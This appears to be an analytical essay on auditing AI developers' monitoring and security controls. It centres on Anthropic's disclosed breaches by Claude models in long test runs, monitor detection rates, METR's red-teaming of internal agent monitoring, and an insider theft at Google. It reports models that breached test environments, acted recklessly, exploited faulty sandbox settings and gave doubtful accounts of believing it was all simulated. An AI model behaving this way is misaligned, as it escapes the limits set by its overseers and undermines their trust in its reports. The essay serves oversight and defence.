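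Having people check a random sample of the records Claude cleared would not help much either. If they examined 299 and found no breach, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent contained one, but with 9.2 million records, nearly 92,000 could still contain breaches. Because real breaches are so rare, Anthropic would learn far more by adding constructed breaches of different kinds to the archive and counting how many the search finds.

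When Claude checks records of Claude's work, the reviewer may share the weaknesses of the model it reviews. Anthropic acknowledged in its October filing that AI systems assigned to assess other models have misbehaved. Searching the records a second time with a different developer's model, or with simpler software that follows fixed rules, would offer some protection against a shared weakness.

Anthropic also changed its explanation in the September account. In July it had called the breaches closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, partly because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs. Early disclosures are valuable because others can act on them, as Anthropic did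 after OpenAI's, but an analyst should treat the count and cause they report as provisional.

### Would the new monitors have caught the breaches?

Anthropic tested several monitors on records of the three breaches it had studied in depth:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that can block an action as it happens | Caught the behavior "reliably" |
| Filters on the public model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
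| Filters that block dangerous actions by Anthropic's coding agent | Would have blocked two of three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Caught two and missed one |

These are real test results, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a miss, especially of the breach it found most concerning. But three breaches are a very small sample. Detecting all three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 percent, and detecting two with a rate as low as 14 percent. Anthropic also built some of these monitors after discovering the breaches, so the designers of those monitors already knew the cases they would be tested on.

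The live monitors could have made a large difference because the runs were long, each involving about 10 to 34 hours of active work. An alarm in the first hour would have given staff time to stop most of the later activity, though some harm may have come early in a run. Running a monitor on the records the next day could only have shortened the time before the victims learned of the breach.

Anthropic has set its new live monitoring software to block a suspicious action, end the task and alert a person. Automatic disconnection suits a test environment better than a service with millions of customers, because a false alarm interrupts only one test. Managers will probably also feel less pressure to turn the software off for this reason. A harmless staged attempt each day to leave the test environment would show whether the software still works.

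The company also searched recent internal tests for models that had broken out of its own isolated environments. It found none that had broken out to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used various faulty settings, but none of these led to a break-in to outside systems.

### An engineer at Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows that monitoring can miss theft by an employee. According to the US Justice Department's indictment, Ding began uploading confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Google did not discover the uploads at the time. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

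In December 2023, Google noticed a further upload by Ding and questioned him. He said that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google did not then check for earlier uploads, which would have contradicted his explanation. Later that month, it learned that Ding had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a new company. It then searched the history of his network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, more than a year and a half after the first one.

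Badge records were also misleading. They showed Ding's badge in use at a Google building while he was in China, and camera footage later showed that another employee had scanned it. A badge system records that a badge was scanned, so it can't establish on its own who was in the building. A site can test for this by comparing the camera image with the employee's photograph for a few randomly chosen entries each week.

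Ding took documents rather than model weights, so a bandwidth limit would hardly have slowed him. If Google had searched its existing records of his past transfers as soon as it confirmed one unauthorized upload, it would probably have found the earlier files weeks sooner, before he resigned. A company can require this search after every confirmed unauthorized upload. It can test the rule by giving its investigators a test account with one obvious upload and several older ones, and checking whether they find them all.

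### What outsiders are allowed to check

Outside reviewers with very different kinds of access have begun to examine developers' claims. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an assessment for METR of part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who work only from a report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't tell whether the monitors it describes are running.

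A METR staff member also spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed, according to the blogger's commentary. This is much stronger evidence than a document review because it shows how the monitoring performs when someone tries to defeat it. But like GAO's purchases with forged licenses, the test shows only that a control can fail, not how often. The published accounts also don't show how long Anthropic's staff would take to respond to a real alarm.

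METR's investigation of the four breaches falls between the two. Under an initial eight-week agreement, Anthropic gives METR wide access to records, including some from outside the period of the breaches, and allows employees to share confidential information with it. METR can therefore check whether Anthropic's account is complete. But like the investigators at Y-12, it will reconstruct past events, so the result will not measure how well the new monitors and procedures work.

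Anthropic's policy also provides for outside review. Since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its mission, has been able to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. This gives managers less freedom to pick a friendly reviewer. The reviewers still assess a report, however, and a later version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), likewise places external review within its rules for risk reports.

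Commitments made with governments are also limited so far. In September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Appointing an auditor doesn't by itself require anyone to stage an intrusion or time a response, since an auditor can do a lot of work using only documents and interviews.

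Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed requiring developers to assess their security and monitoring before they train new frontier models or use them internally. Government agencies or licensed organizations would carry out mandatory tests, and regulators could block training or release if they found the risks unacceptable. Evaluators with access similar to an employee's would also work inside the companies.

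The proposal could produce the missing evidence, but a law that requires "testing" could mandate extensive tests of what a model can do and none of the company's alarms, analysts and guards. To close that gap, the law would have to explicitly require tests of the security response, with results such as the share of planted transfers detected and the time from alarm to cutoff.

Embedded evaluators would see ordinary days as well as prepared ones, as did the guard who filmed his sleeping colleagues at Peach Bottom. They could notice that an alert queue had gone unread for a weekend, or that a temporary exception to a rule was now a year old. They would still need explicit permission to plant a suspicious event without warning the security team. Without it, they could inspect how the response is set up but would have to wait for a real incident to see it work.
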